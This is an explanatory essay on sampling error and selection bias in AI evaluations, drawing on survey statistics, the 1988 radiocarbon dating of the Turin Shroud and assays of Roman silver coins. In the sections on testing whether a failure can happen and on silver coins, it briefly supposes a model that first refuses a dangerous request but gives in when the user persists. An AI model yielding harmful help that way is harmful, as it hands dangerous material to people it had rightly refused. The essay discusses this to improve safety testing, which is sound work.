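# How unrepresentative test samples mislead AI capability and safety evaluations

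## What a test sample is and how it can be precise but wrong

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, scores its performance, and reports the result, usually as a percentage. Developers, governments and outside researchers use these results to decide whether a system is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Those decisions concern everything the system will do once people use it, but the test covers only a few hundred or a few thousand cases. These cases are a sample, and statisticians have argued since the 1890s about when a sample can represent the whole.

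### How an evaluation runs

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to answer the text it receives. Suppose its developer wants to know how often it helps people who ask for dangerous information. A tester collects 1,000 such requests, called prompts, and must then decide exactly what to test. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so the tester picks one. The checkpoint runs in a configuration, which consists of the model, its system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation), its tools, its safeguards, its computing budget and its harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries during a task). Changing any of these can change the answers.

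The harness sends the prompts and stores the replies. In longer tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, the "reply" may be hours of actions and a finished file. A scorer then marks each result. For arithmetic, a line of code can compare the answer with the correct one. For a reply to a dangerous request, the scorer is a human reader or a second language model working from written criteria. If the scorer marks 30 of the 1,000 replies as harmful, the measured rate of harmful replies is 3%. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and help the next time. Careful testers therefore run each prompt more than once.

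A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as whether it can prove a theorem or break into a computer. A safety evaluation measures what the system does, and how often, when it could also do something else. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, illustrate the difference with two of OpenAI's models. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 in coherence and knowledge, yet a safety assessor may judge it the worse of the two, because GPT-2 could never have helped anyone design a weapon. (A test of whether a model is able to help with a weapon is a capability evaluation by this definition, even though safety is the reason for running it.)

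Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed test sets that many groups reuse. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Some benchmark designers presented that rate as the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, and Yu and colleagues recommend "observed frequency" instead. This is sound advice, because if 3% of 1,000 replies were harmful, we have observed only how often the model failed on those prompts. The inference that the model has a 3% chance of giving a harmful reply depends on where the prompts came from.

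### Populations, frames and two kinds of error

The target population is everything the conclusion should cover. For the 3% figure, it might be every conversation in the year after release, every request for dangerous information, or only those requests from people who keep trying after a refusal. These populations have different true rates, so 3% can be close to one and far from another. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) defines the target population for an image classifier as every image that anyone could pass to it, and the classifier's true accuracy as the average over all those images. The average can give more weight to images that turn up often, or to those where a mistake would be serious.

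Testers have no complete list of next year's conversations, so they draw from a sampling frame, the list or pool available to them, which may leave out part of the target population. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) gives the example of a study of a city's households that uses the phone book as the frame and 100 numbers from it as the sample. A household without a listed number cannot enter the sample, however fairly the researcher picks. In AI testing, the frame may be a log of last month's chats, a public benchmark, or the prompts a few people can think of.

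Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, imagine a program that reads street signs and is due for release in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. If every test image shows an American sign, the developer cannot tell how well the program will work in the United Kingdom, where signs follow a different standard, and adding more American images will not help. Random selection does not solve the problem if the pool it draws from is unrepresentative. Baltes and Ralph question whether a random draw makes a sample good when the researcher has already excluded 99% of the population. A random sample of 500 questions from a benchmark supports conclusions only about that benchmark.

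A sample can differ from its population because of two kinds of error. The first, sampling error, is due to chance and shrinks as the sample grows. For a rate p estimated from n random draws, its usual size (the standard error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If 3% of the replies to 1,000 randomly drawn prompts are harmful, the standard error is about 0.54 percentage points, and a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 4%. Using four times as many prompts would halve the interval's width.

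Selection bias is a systematic difference caused by how the items were chosen. It does not shrink as the sample grows, and it can even increase. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) describes a 1998 Dutch household survey whose results statisticians could check against official registers. In the full sample, 12.1% of people received a social allowance. After one month, 47.2% of the sample had responded, and the figure among them was 10.5%. A second month of interviewing mostly added people similar to those who had already responded. It raised the response rate to 59.7%, but the estimate fell to 10.4%. The estimated share of people with a foreign-born parent also became less accurate, falling from 12.9% to 12.5% when the correct value was 15.0%.

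The best-known failure of this kind is the *Literary Digest* poll before the 1936 US presidential election. Zhao (2020) recounts in *Sample representation in the social sciences* that the magazine approached more than 10 million people and received 2.4 million answers, 43% of them for Franklin Roosevelt. He won 62% of the vote. The standard error for a random sample of that size is about 0.03 percentage points, but the actual error was 19 points. The usual textbook explanation is that the magazine drew names from its subscriber list, car registrations and telephone books, which overrepresented wealthy people. Zhao notes a rival explanation, that the error came from the three-quarters who never replied. The standard error doesn't account for either problem.

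### What "representative" can mean

People usually answer such worries by calling the sample representative. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller thought the word so ambiguous that they wrote four papers about it in 1979 and 1980. They searched the literature and identified nine interpretations, by Schouten and colleagues' count. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) covers six of them, and the table applies those six to a developer's claim to have tested a model on "a representative set of 1,000 prompts".

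| Sense of the word | What the developer would be claiming |
|---|---|
| Acclaim | The set is a good one, on no stated grounds |
| Absence of selective forces | Nobody's preference, and no feature of a prompt, affected which prompts got in |
| Miniature | If 12% of real prompts concern health, then 120 of the 1,000 do |
| Typical or ideal cases | Each prompt resembles what an average user sends |
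| Coverage | Every relevant kind of prompt appears, in whatever proportion |
| Pointer to a method | A description of the sampling procedure follows later |

These claims conflict, since a set with full coverage contains far too many strange prompts to be typical. The miniature is the most attractive of the six but, taken strictly, is impossible. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that nobody can check every variable, and that a true miniature would also have to match every combination of variables. Twenty yes-or-no features of a prompt make more than a million combinations, far more than 1,000 prompts can reproduce.

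In 1934, the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. In his definition, which Zhao quotes, a method is representative if it lets the statistician attach an interval to every possible sample, and those intervals miss the true value no more often than a limit fixed in advance, whatever the population looks like. On this approach, a representative sample is one drawn so that a tester can estimate a stated quantity in the target population with known error. The term therefore has meaning only when the population and the quantity are specified. The same 1,000 prompts may be representative for estimating the average length of a reply but useless for estimating the rate of harmful replies.

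Zhao thinks Neyman's standard is too strict. True random sampling is rare in the social sciences, and a random sample can still be unbalanced by chance, so Zhao prefers to judge a sample by its balance on the features that matter, however the researcher obtained it. AI testers have reason to sympathise, because no sampling frame can list future conversations. But balancing a sample protects only against differences in the features the researcher thought to balance. Goldman and Tsotsos mention an example from Neyman's 1934 paper, in which a deliberately chosen sample of Italian localities gave unsatisfactory results on the variables its designers had not controlled.

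### Meng's identity

How much damage can a slight tilt in selection do? The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact answer for averages. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts by giving every member of the population a marker R, equal to 1 if the member is in the sample and 0 if not. Let G be the outcome of interest, say 1 for a conversation with a harmful reply and 0 for any other, and let f be the fraction of the population in the sample. The sample average minus the population average then equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. Covariance is correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

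error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being sampled and the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The equation involves no assumption about randomness. It is algebra, and it holds for any sample taken from any finite population.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 conversations and examines 100,000 of them for a behaviour that occurs in half of the full set. Then f is 0.1, the middle factor is √9 = 3, and σ is 0.5. Let ρ be 0.05, which most researchers would consider negligible. The error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points, so the company reports 57.5% instead of 50%. The standard error it would report is 0.16 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 57.2% to 57.8%. The true rate is more than forty standard errors away from the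 estimate.

The sampling bias behind that result is easy to overlook. Conversations with the behaviour had an 11.5% chance of entering the sample, compared with 8.5% for those without it. Favouring longer chats, or chats from users who clicked a feedback button, could create a similar bias.

Meng also converts such samples into the number of random draws that would give the same accuracy. That number is at most f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For the company's 100,000 conversations, the limit is (1/9)/0.0025, or about 44. Examining half of all its conversations, with the same correlation, would raise the limit only to 400. Meng applies this to the 2016 American presidential election, where data from a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would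 give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 randomly chosen voters.

With a larger population, a biased sample can look more precise without becoming more accurate. If the company has 10 million conversations and examines a million, with the correlation still at 0.05 and the sampled fraction still a tenth, the error stays at 7.5 points while the reported standard error falls to 0.05 points. Under random sampling, the error would typically shrink too, because ρ falls roughly as one over the square root of the population size. For the original million conversations, ρ would be about 0.001 and the typical error 0.15 points.

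A sample is therefore not flawed just because it is a small fraction of the population. Goldman and Tsotsos ask whether a billion test images could be enough for a target population of 10²⁰. They would be far more than enough if they were drawn at random, but if they came from search engines, we could conclude very little from their number.

Most evaluations test a tiny fraction of the conversations they are meant to represent. When 1,000 prompts stand for a billion conversations, the middle factor in the identity is about 1,000. If the true rate is 50%, a correlation of just 0.0002 then produces an error of ten percentage points. A correlation of that size arises when conversations with the behaviour are one and a half times as likely to enter the test as the others.

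Applying the identity to AI tests raises three difficulties. It assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so a scorer who mislabels replies adds a different kind of error. It also assumes the sample is part of the population, but a tester may invent a prompt unlike anything a user will ever send. The biggest difficulty is that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, since everything in the sample has R equal to 1. Meng could calculate ρ for the election because the votes were eventually counted. A developer can do something similar after release by checking its forecasts against real use, but when deciding whether to release, it has to rely on what it knows about how the prompts were chosen.

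### How often, and whether at all

So far the aim has been to estimate how often something happens. Testers often have an equally legitimate aim, which is to find out whether it can happen at all. Suppose a tester wants to know whether any wording will get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. A random sample of last month's chats won't help, because most of them concern recipes and homework. The tester should instead write the attacks most likely to work, since one success is enough to show that the model can be made to give the explanation.

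A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (2023) who had worked on product reliability described a test of this kind, in which engineers took ten units off a production line and ran them under stress until they broke. They wanted to learn which parts wear out first and how long they last, and they did not use reliability statistics. Meng's identity does not help with such tests because it concerns averages. When a listener asked how to define his measure for the largest or smallest value in a population, Meng called it an open problem.

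A hand-picked set of hard prompts can therefore be useful for finding possible failures but worthless for estimating how often they occur. Suppose a team writes 200 difficult prompts and the model fails on 40. The team has shown that the model can fail, and probably how. But the 20% failure rate depends as much on the team's skill as on the model, and a more skilled team would get a higher rate, say 35%. The opposite mistake is to take a low failure rate in ordinary use as proof that a failure cannot occur, when the sample may have included no one who was trying to cause it. How much a run with no failures rules out depends on the sample size.

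Even a tester who needs to estimate a rate sometimes should not sample groups in proportion to their size. Bergman and colleagues discuss a detector of hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of posts would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, with too few from Angola or Mozambique to judge how well the detector works there. This matters because the meaning of a word can vary by country. For example, "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. The tester should instead divide the population into groups, or strata, and sample the small ones at a higher rate. Chasalow and Levy explain that probability sampling has allowed unequal chances of selection since Neyman, provided that the sampler knows the chances and corrects for them.

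That correction can turn results on hard cases into an estimate of the overall failure rate. If difficult requests make up 1% of real conversations and the model fails on 20% of them and 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.2% plus 0.099%, or about 0.3%. Using 20% as the rate in ordinary use would overstate it by a factor of nearly 70. The calculation requires the share of difficult requests in real use and a random sample of those requests. A hand-picked set, such as a collection of the prompts that worked best, provides neither.

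### A comparison from archaeometry

Archaeometry, the scientific measurement of ancient objects to find their age, composition and the origin of their raw materials, has faced similar trouble for decades. Testing is costly and often destroys the material tested, so an owner may release only a few threads or milligrams. The conclusion is then applied to the whole object, or even to the mint or century that produced it. In 1988 three laboratories dated the Turin Shroud, a linen cloth more than four metres long, from a strip cut at one corner. AI testers are in a comparable position when long tasks and expert scorers are expensive and a short test has to support a decision about a whole release. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) traces the German word for a sample, *Stichprobe*, to a mining text of 1583, where it meant taking a spoonful of molten material to find how much metal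 it contained. Meng uses the example of soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well. A finished cloth, a struck coin or a year of conversations is not mixed in this way, so a small sample may not represent the whole. The comparison with archaeometry is limited because a cloth changes little while experts debate it, whereas users change what they ask and developers replace the model.

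## Uneven material: the Turin Shroud and silver coins

Statisticians call a material heterogeneous when its parts differ, so that a test result depends on which part someone tests. Measurement noise is the scatter a laboratory gets when it measures the same piece repeatedly. Language models have both. Noise can make a model refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. But if the model refuses a request nearly every time in English and seldom in Zulu, the difference is heterogeneity, and a tester won't find it by running the English prompts another hundred times.

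Averaging reduces noise. If one reading of a linen thread's age has an error of 40 years, the average of sixteen readings of that thread has an error of 10 years. But if a thread elsewhere in the cloth would give an age 100 years older, the ±10 years applies only to the first thread. To learn about the whole cloth, an analyst has to measure several pieces and check whether they differ by more than the noise allows. If different laboratories measured different pieces, the differences may still come from the instruments. Analysts therefore include control samples, whose true value they know, to see whether the laboratories agree on ordinary material.

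### The 1988 dating

Radiocarbon dating estimates how long ago a plant or animal died. A living flax plant takes in carbon from the air, including a tiny proportion of radioactive carbon-14. The intake stops at harvest, and half of the remaining carbon-14 decays about every 5,730 years. A laboratory measures what is left and converts it into a radiocarbon age in years before present (BP), where "present" means 1950. The proportion of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so the laboratory uses a calibration curve, based on tree rings of known age, to turn the radiocarbon age into calendar dates. The method destroys the sample, because the laboratory has to burn it.

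The Shroud measures 4.4 metres by 1.1 metres and has faint front and back images of a man with the wounds of a whipping and a crucifixion. Many people believe it wrapped the body of Jesus. According to *Radiocarbon Dating of the Shroud of Turin* (Damon, Donahue and colleagues, 1989), older methods would have consumed about 500 square centimetres of the cloth, which its owners would not accept. Accelerator mass spectrometry, a technique from the 1970s that counts carbon-14 atoms directly instead of waiting for them to decay, needed only a few square centimetres.

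At a meeting in Turin in 1986, seven laboratories agreed that five of them would use the new accelerator technique and two would count decays in small gas counters. In October 1987 the Archbishop of Turin, acting for the Holy See, chose only three laboratories, at the universities of Arizona and Oxford and at ETH in Zurich, all of which used accelerators. *Statistical and Proactive Analysis of an Inter-Laboratory Comparison* (Di Lazzaro, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) says the main reason was to sacrifice less cloth.

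The physicist Harry Gove, who had helped to develop the accelerator technique, ran one of the four rejected laboratories. Gove (1989), in *Progress in Radiocarbon Dating the Shroud of Turin*, set out his objections before the results were known. He thought the most serious change was the cut from seven laboratories to three, because one faulty result stands out among seven, but among three nobody can be sure which is wrong. He also worried that all the samples would come from essentially the same place. Any contamination that survived cleaning would then affect every laboratory's result and leave them "in agreement but wrong", although he thought this unlikely.

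On 21 April 1988 Giovanni Riggi, a microanalyst from Turin, cut a strip from one corner of the Shroud, next to the spot where a Belgian textile expert had taken a sample in 1973. Damon and colleagues give its size as about 10 by 70 millimetres, and Di Lazzaro and colleagues as about 8 by 2 centimetres. Even the larger figure is only about 0.03% of the cloth. The organisers trimmed the strip, kept part of it in reserve and divided the rest. The main pieces had lain side by side in the order Arizona, Zurich, Oxford, so each laboratory received a different part of the strip. Arizona's piece was underweight, so the organisers added a second, smaller piece from the reserve.

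Each laboratory also received three controls: linen from a Nubian tomb of the eleventh or twelfth century, linen from an Egyptian mummy about 1,900 years old, and threads from a French bishop's cope of about 1300. The tests were not fully blind, because the laboratories could recognise the Shroud's herringbone weave. Arizona obtained four dates for the Shroud, Oxford three and Zurich five, making twelve in all. The table gives each laboratory's average date in years BP, with its stated error.

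| Fabric | Arizona | Zurich | Oxford | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shroud | 646 ± 31 | 676 ± 24 | 750 ± 30 | 6.4 |
| Nubian linen | 927 ± 32 | 941 ± 23 | 940 ± 30 | 0.1 |
| Mummy linen | 1,995 ± 46 | 1,940 ± 30 | 1,980 ± 35 | 1.3 |
| Cope threads | 722 ± 43 | 685 ± 34 | 755 ± 30 | 2.4 |

Damon and colleagues gave the Shroud's linen a calibrated date of AD 1260–1390, with at least 95% confidence. They called the results "conclusive evidence" that the linen was medieval.

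### Testing whether the laboratories agreed

The last column of the table comes from a test of homogeneity, which compares the gaps between laboratories with the errors they stated. For the Shroud, the calculation starts with an average that gives each laboratory a weight of one divided by its squared error, so that more precise results count for more. This weighted mean is 689 years BP. The next step is to divide each laboratory's distance from 689 by its own error, square the result and add up the three squares:

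χ² = (43/31)² + (61/30)² + (13/24)² ≈ 1.92 + 4.13 + 0.29 ≈ 6.35

If all three laboratories had measured linen of the same age and stated their errors correctly, this sum would average 2, the number of laboratories minus one (the degrees of freedom). With two degrees of freedom, the probability of a sum at least as large as x is e^(−x/2), which is about 0.04 for 6.35. Damon and colleagues printed it as 5%. Oxford's result accounts for nearly two thirds of the sum.

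A probability of 0.04 is moderate evidence of a real difference. Noise alone would produce a disagreement this large about once in 24 tries. The laboratories tested four fabrics, and if all four were uniform, the chance that at least one would look this uneven is about 16%. However, the Shroud was the main subject of the tests from the start and was not singled out afterwards as the worst of the four.

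The same dates can yield a higher figure. In *Radiocarbon Dating of the Turin Shroud*, Casabianca, Marinelli and colleagues (2019) calculated a chi-squared of 8.60 from the twelve individual dates, well above the usual 5% cut-off of 5.99. The increase comes mostly from Arizona. In *Regression analysis with partially labelled regressors*, Riani, Atkinson and colleagues (2012) explain that the errors on Arizona's individual dates omit one source of error, which the laboratory included only in its average. Without it, Arizona's average appears to have an error of about 17 years instead of 31, which makes the gap between Arizona's and Oxford's results look more serious than it was.

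Damon and colleagues noticed the scatter and wrote that the stated errors were unlikely to account for all of it. They therefore took the unweighted average, 691, and estimated its error from the spread of the three results. This gave 31 years, about twice the 16 from the weighted calculation. For a 95% range they multiplied 31 by 2.6, the value from Student's t distribution (which allows for an error estimated from few results) with five degrees of freedom. The choice of five was partly a judgement, since the right number lay somewhere between two, if only the three laboratory averages count, and nine, if the scatter within each laboratory is used. With two, the multiplier would have been 4.3 and the range 691 ± 133 instead of 691 ± 81. The wider range, 558 to 824 years BP, is still medieval.

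### A trend along the strip

Riani and colleagues tested whether the disagreement followed the position of the samples. They knew where each laboratory's piece had come from but not how the laboratory had cut it up, so they listed the plausible arrangements. There were 168 for Arizona, 96 for Zurich and 24 for Oxford, which combine to give 387,072 layouts. For each layout they fitted a regression relating the twelve ages to position along and across the strip.

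Position across the strip made no detectable difference. All 387,072 layouts gave a slope in the same direction along the strip's length, with younger dates towards Arizona's main piece, but they fell into two groups by the strength of the trend. The slope was typically about 2.8 times its standard error in one group, which would be hard to put down to chance, and only about 0.6 times in the other. The weak group consisted of layouts in which Arizona had dated both of its pieces and one of its two youngest dates came from the small extra piece at the far end.

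Riani and colleagues rejected every layout that included the small piece, because each left one date far out of line with the other eleven. They concluded that Arizona had dated only its larger piece, though the 1989 article had not mentioned this. Timothy Jull of the Arizona laboratory later confirmed this to them. The trend was significant in nearly all the remaining layouts, and Di Lazzaro and colleagues estimated it at about 50 years per centimetre.

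The confirmation is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the number of layouts might suggest, because all 387,072 regressions use the same twelve dates. Each laboratory also had its own stretch of the strip, so a difference between places would look almost the same as a difference between laboratories. Even if three laboratories disagree for reasons unrelated to position, their averages will rise or fall steadily along the strip one time in three. The positions within each laboratory's piece could have separated the two explanations, but nobody had recorded them.

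The trend cannot hold across the whole cloth either. At 50 years per centimetre, a radiocarbon age of 691 years would fall to zero within about 14 centimetres, and the cloth beyond that would have a negative age. Casabianca and colleagues make the same point. If the trend is real, its cause must be local to that corner.

The laboratories that disagreed on the Shroud agreed on all three control samples, so a general fault in their instruments is unlikely to explain the disagreement. This argument is good but depends somewhat on the method of analysis. When Riani and colleagues weighted every date equally, only the Shroud showed differences between laboratories. When they instead weighted the dates by adjusted errors, all three controls showed significant differences too, two of them much more strongly than the Shroud. They preferred equal weights, partly because the stated errors did not match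 the scatter in the data.

Walsh and Schwalbe (2020), in *An instructive inter-laboratory comparison*, also found the Shroud dates heterogeneous and the control dates consistent. They suggest that the carbon in the strip may have varied from place to place, or that the laboratories' different cleaning methods may have left different amounts of contamination behind. The second explanation would account for the agreement on the controls if the controls were cleaner to begin with. They propose experiments to decide between the two.

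Casabianca and colleagues used raw measurements that the British Museum released in 2017 after a freedom of information request. The museum had done the statistical analysis in 1988, and scholars had spent decades asking the laboratories for their raw data without success. The files showed that Arizona had made eight measurements, ranging from 540 to 753 years BP, and combined them in pairs to give the four it published. Arizona had also enlarged the errors on two of the eight, explaining that its reference standards had been about 1% off during those runs. With the original errors, the eight measurements gave a chi-squared of 19.24, against a cut-off of 14.07. The enlarged errors reduced it to 14.45, still above the cut-off.

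The raw dates did not settle whether the three laboratories' results differed by more than chance. A chi-squared test gave 15.99, far above the cut-off of 5.99 for a significant difference. But an analysis of variance, which compares the gaps between laboratories with the scatter inside each one and ignores the stated errors, gave a probability of 0.075, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The two tests differ because the chi-squared test assumes that the laboratories stated their errors correctly, which is also in doubt.

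Another response is to remove the extreme dates. The statistician Andrés Christen did this in 1994, when his method identified the youngest date (591) and the oldest (795) as outliers. The other ten agreed with one another and with the published age. Riani and colleagues object that when there is a real trend, samples from the two ends should give extreme dates, so discarding those dates will hide the trend. AI testers can make the same mistake if they remove a few unusually bad results as glitches before checking whether the prompts that produced them have something in common.

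### The case for the medieval date

Gove, who had criticised the plan, judged the results credible in *Dating the Turin Shroud* (1990), although the procedure differed substantially from the one he had wanted. One popular objection was that the corner was a medieval repair, so the three laboratories had correctly dated the repair rather than the original cloth. Gove replied that even modern "invisible" mending is easy to detect under a microscope, and that all three had examined their samples that way. Two textile experts had also been present when Riggi cut the strip.

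Di Lazzaro and colleagues take the idea of a repair more seriously. They cite infrared studies in which fibres trimmed from the strip differed from fibres elsewhere on the cloth, and reports of cotton in threads from the neighbouring 1973 sample. They also mention that a leftover Arizona piece was 0.25 millimetres thick, while the part kept in reserve averaged 0.39. But they acknowledge that a textile expert who examined the adjacent area by eye found no join or mending.

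For *Investigating a Dated Piece of the Shroud of Turin* (2010), Freer-Waters and Jull examined a remaining piece of the Arizona laboratory's sample under a microscope. They found no coating or dye, only minor contaminants, and nothing to contradict the view that the piece came from the main cloth. Jull had been a member of the 1988 team, so this was not an outside check. But he and Freer-Waters knew where their piece had come from, and they describe the material behind the contrary reports as less well documented.

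The historical evidence does not depend on the strip. In Scientific American's *DNA analysis claiming new origins for the Shroud of Turin*, the historian Andrea Nicolotti traces the first record of the cloth to the 1350s, when a church official displayed it at Lirey in France. Between 1355 and 1382 a Norman scholar called it an obvious fake, and in about 1389 the local bishop told the pope that an artist had confessed to making it. Nicolotti adds that no loom in the Mediterranean region could weave such a large cloth in this pattern before the Middle Ages.

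The published range of 1260–1390 therefore includes the decade in which the cloth first appears in the records. Gove thought this was hard to explain as a coincidence, because whatever made a first-century cloth look younger would have had to shift its date by more than a thousand years and happen to land in the right century. Karapanagiotis (2025), in *The Shroud of Turin*, reviewed the published challenges and concluded that they do not overturn the radiocarbon date, though he would like laboratories to date new samples from different parts of the cloth.

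### Three claims that people confuse

Much of the argument mixes three claims that each need separate evidence: that the samples differed, that the published interval was too narrow, and that the medieval date is wrong.

There is moderate evidence that the shroud samples differed. The laboratories' results for the shroud disagreed by more than their stated errors would explain, while their results for the controls agreed much better. This evidence does not establish whether the difference came from the linen, its contamination or the laboratories' treatment of it.

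The claim that the interval was too narrow is plausible, although Damon and colleagues had already widened it to allow for the scatter. Their method still assumed that the three laboratories were all estimating one age. Di Lazzaro and colleagues argue that if the measured age changes along the strip, no single average and interval can describe it properly. A wider interval would be more cautious but would have the same defect. The 95% interval also covered only the variation among pieces of one strip, not any difference between that strip and the middle of the cloth.

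The statistics do not show that the date is wrong. Casabianca and colleagues acknowledge that every individual date, raw or published, is medieval, and Di Lazzaro and colleagues state that they do not claim the radiocarbon results are incorrect. The same laboratories dated the mummy linen, which comes from roughly the period of Jesus, to about 1,964 years BP. The Shroud's average was 691, which is 1,273 years younger, while the three laboratories' dates for the Shroud differed by at most 104 years. A first-century origin would require either a very large amount of later carbon or a strip that did not belong to the original cloth, and a chi-squared test cannot establish either one.

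A single strip is also a better sample for some purposes than for others. Weavers normally make a cloth from flax harvested at about the same time, so if the strip is original, its age should be close to the whole cloth's. That inference relies on knowing how people make linen, which wouldn't justify using the same strip to estimate how much candle wax or smoke the whole cloth had absorbed. AI testers rarely have a comparable reason to expect uniformity. Nothing about how developers build a language model implies that it will give harmful answers equally often to questions about cooking, medicine and explosives.

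### Silver on the surface

Roman silver coins are a less contested example of uneven material, and researchers have checked the first results by looking inside the coins. In the 1970s David Walker published a large study of the silver in Roman coins. He used X-ray fluorescence, which identifies the elements in an object from the X-rays they give off when X-rays are directed at it. This leaves the coin intact but measures only a thin outer layer. Langmuir (2018), in a thesis on Walker's results, puts the number of coins at more than 5,000 and notes that historians of the Roman economy have cited the figures widely.

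When a mint mixed copper into the silver for these coins, it removed some of the copper from the surface so that they looked pure. Walker assumed that the surface represented the whole coin, so his figures for the silver content were far too high and very variable, according to a project description on Ancient World Online (2015).

Butcher and Ponting, in *The Denarius in the First Century*, avoided the problem by drilling into each coin and analysing metal from its core. Their largest correction was to the denarius, the standard silver coin, after the emperor Nero debased it in AD 64. Walker had put its silver content at about 93%, but the drilled samples gave about 80%. Butcher and Ponting's figure includes the traces of gold, lead and bismuth that Roman refiners left in their silver, so the difference in silver alone is slightly more than 13 percentage points. Walker's figure understated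 the copper Nero added by a factor of about three.

The drilled coins also show that Otho, who ruled for part of the civil war of AD 68–69, debased the denarius. The mint at Rome had raised the standard to about 90% silver at the end of Nero's reign. Otho lowered it again to almost 80%, and Vespasian kept it there. Before this correction, historians had blamed Vespasian for debasing the coin to pay for the war.

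The error appears only in coins that the mint had debased, which were the ones historians most needed to identify. A coin of pure silver has no copper to remove, so its surface gives the right answer. Subtracting 13 points from every result would therefore not have corrected the error. This also explains why Butcher and Ponting could confirm the outline of a reform that Walker had identified under Domitian, who restored the coinage to pure silver for a few years, while rejecting Walker's figure for Nero.

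A safety test could fail in the same way if it covered only a model's first reply to each dangerous request. A model that refuses at first but gives in when the user persists would get the same score as one that refuses throughout.

Historians have found the same problem in coins from the Republic. Cicero described a currency crisis of about 86 BC, when nobody could tell what their money was worth. *Suspicious Silver* in Archaeology (2022) reports that earlier researchers sampled the surfaces of coins from those years and found only a slight fall in purity. When Butcher, Ponting and their team drilled into the cores, they found a brief but dramatic debasement that fits Cicero's account.

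Drilling damages the coin, and museums do not always allow it. Hampshire, Butcher and colleagues (2019), in *Using Negative Muons as a Probe for Depth Profiling Silver Roman Coinage*, tried an alternative that uses muons, particles similar to electrons but about 200 times as heavy. Researchers can control how deep the muons stop and identify the metal there from the resulting X-rays.

Analysing the core avoids the problem of uneven silver within a coin, but silver content also varies between coins. Butcher and Ponting found that Vespasian's denarii from Rome were about 80% silver, while those from his western mints were about 92–96%. Seven of his early coins from Ephesus varied so much, with some as low as 45%, that the mint seems to have had no control over the silver content. Accurate measurements of coins from Rome would therefore give the wrong figure for the western coins, and an average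 across all the mints would describe few of the coins in use.

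## Which tasks are tested

An average score across varied tasks can mislead because AI systems do some kinds of work far better than others. The score therefore depends on how much of each kind the tester includes.

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs and can carry out a task by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Both rates count successes without human intervention between 1 August and 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

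Suppose a test suite (a set of tasks) contains only these two kinds of work. If 80% of its tasks are monitoring, the expected score is 0.8 × 79 + 0.2 × 25, or about 68%. If only 20% are monitoring, the expected score for the same agents is about 36%. If monitoring has a share w of the suite and a share W of the real workload, the suite's score is wrong by (w − W) × 54 percentage points, where 54 is the gap between the two success rates. Adding more tasks in the same proportions doesn't change this error.

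A tester who knows the real workload still has to decide how to weight it. Suppose researchers delegate 80 monitoring tasks, each worth half an hour of human work, and 20 serving tasks worth eight hours each. Monitoring makes up 80% of the tasks but only 20% of the hours. Because the agents do better at monitoring, they score 68% when tasks count equally and 36% when hours do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that OpenAI reports success rates on delegated tasks, whereas Anthropic weights tasks by human working time when it estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads. Anthropic's figure was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. It can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, partly because Claude can "lead" a task while a human supervises.

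The mix of tasks can also change over time. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The models have almost certainly improved, but OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure the improvement in the models alone. In the two-task example, moving from 20% monitoring to 80% would nearly double the score of an unchanged model. There is some evidence of such a shift in an earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which listed monitoring among the uses of agents that had grown most since January. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate.

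The success rate also depends on how OpenAI defines success. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If open-ended work is harder to judge, this excludes a larger share of it than of other work. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

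### How tasks get into a test suite

Benchmark designers want tasks that they can score cheaply and run thousands of times. These requirements affect the result because the chosen tasks are not a random sample of all the work people do.

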